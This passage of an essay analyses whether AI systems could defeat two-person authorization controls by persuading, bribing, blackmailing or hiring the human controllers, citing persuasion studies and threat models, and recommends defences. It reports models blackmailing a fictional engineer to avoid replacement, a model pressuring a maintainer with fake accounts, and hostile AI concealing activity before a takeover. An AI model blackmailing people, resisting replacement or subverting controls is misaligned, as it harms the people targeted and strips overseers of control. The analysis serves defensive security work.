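Nobody knows whether an AI would have a similar advantage in proposing a crime. If it did, the advantage would grow with the number of controllers. Suppose a human recruiter wins over a given controller 5% of the time and an AI 15% of the time. Against two controllers who decide independently, the human succeeds 0.25% of the time and the AI 2.25%, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold. But the AI still succeeds less often against the pair than the human does against a single controller.

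Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations disappeared within five months. The fading would be a problem for a spy service that wants an agent to stay loyal for years, but it hardly matters to an adversary who needs one approval the same day.

### From opinions to actions

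Changing someone's opinion is still far from getting them to commit a crime. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across them the two effects were essentially uncorrelated. The increase in signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

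If controllers respond in the same way, an AI would have the most success persuading those who already have a grievance or some sympathy for its aims. With a fixed pair, it would have only two people to choose from. Signing a petition also carries almost no risk, while a controller who approves a false payment risks prison.

There is some evidence that AI can shift people's sense of right and wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. They became stricter or more lenient, depending on which side the chatbot took, and the shift was larger two weeks later. They didn't realize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If this holds up in larger groups, an AI could lower a controller's reservation price before making any offer,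 as Burkett thinks patient recruiters do. However, people who judge an act more leniently won't necessarily commit it.

### Tailoring the offer

The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a message to the person helps. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested AI-written charity appeals in two studies, and personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an AI that misjudges a controller might do better with a generic message.

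The largest test found very little benefit from giving a model information about the person it was trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, in which some models received details such as the person's age, political views and reasons for an opinion. These details added 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect on average, and never more than one point. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

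By contrast, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that an older model, GPT-4, was more persuasive in online debates when it had basic personal information about its opponent. Both *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describe the findings on personalization as conflicting. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were much larger, so it is safer to assume that personalization has a small effect, at least for political arguments.

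But the political experiments tested tailored arguments, and people gained nothing by agreeing, whereas a briber changes what a controller stands to gain. The saving from tailored offers depends on knowing each controller's price, not on whether personalized arguments are more convincing, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI could find out those prices.

### Finding a secret

An AI may be able to learn a controller's weak points from records it can already read. Anthropic has tested AI models in a fictional version of this situation. A model working for a company reads in the company's emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair.

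The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have stopped blackmailing the engineer in such tests. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and three models from other companies did so about 80% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options. The engineer was fictional, so the test could show whether a model would attempt blackmail but not whether a real person would give in.

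*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to training that teaches Claude why some actions are better than others. It warns that training a model on scenarios very similar to the test can lower its blackmail rate without making it behave much better elsewhere. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a more recent model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

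To get past a two-person control by blackmail, an AI needs a secret about each controller whose approval it wants. Suppose it can find a usable secret about one controller in ten. It would then have usable secrets about both members of a particular pair only 1% of the time. If any two of ten controllers could give approval, it would have usable secrets about at least two of them 26% of the time. An AI system that handles a company's email is well placed to find such secrets, which is a reason to deny it access to the controllers' messages.

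### Hiring people

AI systems can already pay people to do things for them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

Most of the site's customers still seem to be people. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an AI agent or bot, but the labels can't be verified from the public data. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 earlier listings and found that about a third had arrived through channels meant for software, which people can also use.

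Some workers will do a job without knowing its purpose. One listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did the job, although the listing gave no reason for it. Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings for more suspect tasks, including identity impersonation and reconnaissance. The median pay across all the listings was $25.

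An AI could use such workers to help recruit controllers, for example by finding out who works at a site or meeting a controller for dinner. Intermediaries apparently did something similar for Drift's attackers at industry conferences. But it is much easier to hire a stranger to walk in circles than to hire a controller to break a rule, because the controller usually knows what the approval will do. To exploit workers' ignorance, an AI would have to deceive the controllers too, as Drift's attackers did.

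AI agents have also hired people for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, a company that experiments with AI-run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by video with its camera off, and hired two people. When one applicant asked about the camera, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they don't have to trust Luna to pay them.

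### Why would a controller believe an AI?

Somebody who takes a bribe from an AI has no guarantee that it will keep its promise. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person. That could be a serious problem for a worker with unpaid wages, but it makes little difference to somebody taking a bribe, because no court would enforce a human briber's promise either.

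RentAHuman tries to solve the problem by holding the payment until the job is complete, but a worker can still go unpaid. One of Mehta and Deshkumar's researchers applied for a small task, did it and sent proof, but the person or program behind the listing never accepted the application or paid. For an openly criminal bribe, the AI would also need someone willing to hold the money, or a smart contract if a program can verify the approval.

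A promise of better treatment after a takeover is even harder to believe. Once in charge, the AI would no longer need the controllers, and nobody could force it to keep its word. Controllers would have to believe that it values honesty for its own sake or still needs a reputation for keeping promises. An AI that people have relied on for years might be more convincing than an anonymous one, but it would also be easier for investigators to identify.

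Payments also leave traces. The AI needs an account or a digital wallet, and the controller may have to explain the sudden income. At Punjab National Bank, the alleged payments came to light only after the fraud was discovered. The risk of being traced may deter a controller, but tracing is too slow to stop an act that is over within an hour. An AI can also avoid leaving a payment trail by using threats or offering a favour, such as a job for a relative.

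### Reaching everyone

An AI's clearest advantage over a human recruiter is time. Each copy of the AI can cultivate a different controller for months, so approaching 50 controllers need not take longer than approaching two. The copies could also compare what they learn about controllers who know each other.

An AI adversary would still need a way to reach the controllers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many messaging systems require users to prove who they are, and that it would be hard to get people to talk to an AI for 15 minutes unless they were paid, as the study's participants were. A bank could block outside messages to the accounts its controllers use for approvals. It couldn't easily stop an AI from contacting them at home, but if the AI had to persuade them days in advance, they would have time to reconsider or report it.

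The chance that someone reports the AI rises quickly with the number of pairs it has to win over at once, and a takeover might require many. Suppose it approaches 100 controllers at 50 sites and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about one in 38,000. If the AI were so good at choosing and persuading people that each had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be 37%. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether AI can make people less likely to report an offer, which the persuasion experiments didn't measure.

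How much a report harms the AI depends on where the AI runs. If the developer can identify the system, one report could lead the developer to shut it down and warn other organizations. For this sort of reason, Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well most of the time and to wait until they have a real chance of winning. If the AI runs on servers that nobody has found, a report may harm it no more than exposure harmed the people who texted T-Mobile's employees.

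A controller's report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Karnofsky describes AI systems that control a company's servers and make everything appear normal. If an AI system sorts the security team's messages, controllers need another way to raise the alarm, such as going to see a particular person.

### Defenders with AI

Employers can use AI too. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 RentAHuman listings with one false alarm, although the researchers had written the rules after studying the same listings. A capable AI model could probably recognize subtler requests, and might also detect attempts to recruit controllers through their work accounts.

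AI also makes it cheaper to stage false pitches, so a bank could test its controllers with realistic ones throughout the year. This would probably be more useful than teaching controllers to recognize AI, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Karnofsky doubts that defensive AI would be enough if AI systems on both sides were willing to cooperate against people. Even without cooperation, a defender that uses the same model as the attacker may have the same blind spots. A monitoring system should therefore be able to block an act or raise an alarm, but not give one of the approvals.

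### What an AI leaves in place

AI would weaken the limits set by a recruiter's time and skill more than those set by the controllers' willingness to collude. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one controller who refuses every offer can still block the act, however many copies of the AI ask.

Better persuasion might reduce the number of such people. In the earlier example, 30% of suitable candidates would refuse any sum, so a pair would stop the buyer 51% of the time. If an AI could persuade half of those people without money, the pair would stop it only 28% of the time. No experiment has tested whether an AI can do this to people who have passed a security check and know what is at stake, and a fully realistic experiment would be unethical.

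An AI can't turn a key or make a missing controller available just by talking to people. The rules that help against human recruiters, such as fixed pairs and a delay before the act, should also help against AI. The delay may need to be longer or the alarm faster, because an AI can contact every controller on the same day.

### Replacing the controllers

An AI adversary does not need to persuade the controllers if an organization has already replaced them with AI systems. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do those people's work and obey one leader, the leader no longer depends on their cooperation.

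If a rule requires approval from two AI systems but both are copies of one model, a single flaw or hidden instruction could affect both, and there would effectively be only one controller. Forethought warns that a few compromised systems could pass a secret loyalty to a whole AI workforce. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Using different providers would help, although their models could still share some faults, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

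### Two-party authorization at AI companies

AI companies use two-person controls to protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief with enough computing power can use stolen weights to run the model without the company's safeguards. In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to the weights among more than 100 measures. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, the limit slows a theft even if both people have approved the access, and gives others time to notice. However, Anthropic's policy at the time did not require these measures to stop sophisticated insiders, so it offered no assurance against two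 of them colluding.

Forethought recommends that AI companies make their security robust even against senior executives, who might want to give a model a secret loyalty or use a version without safeguards. An executive may be able to choose both controllers and dismiss one who refuses, so adding a third employee may not help much. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many protections, but notes that the leader could not remove some, such as government oversight. A company could likewise protect its weights by requiring an approval from someone outside the company, whom no executive can dismiss.
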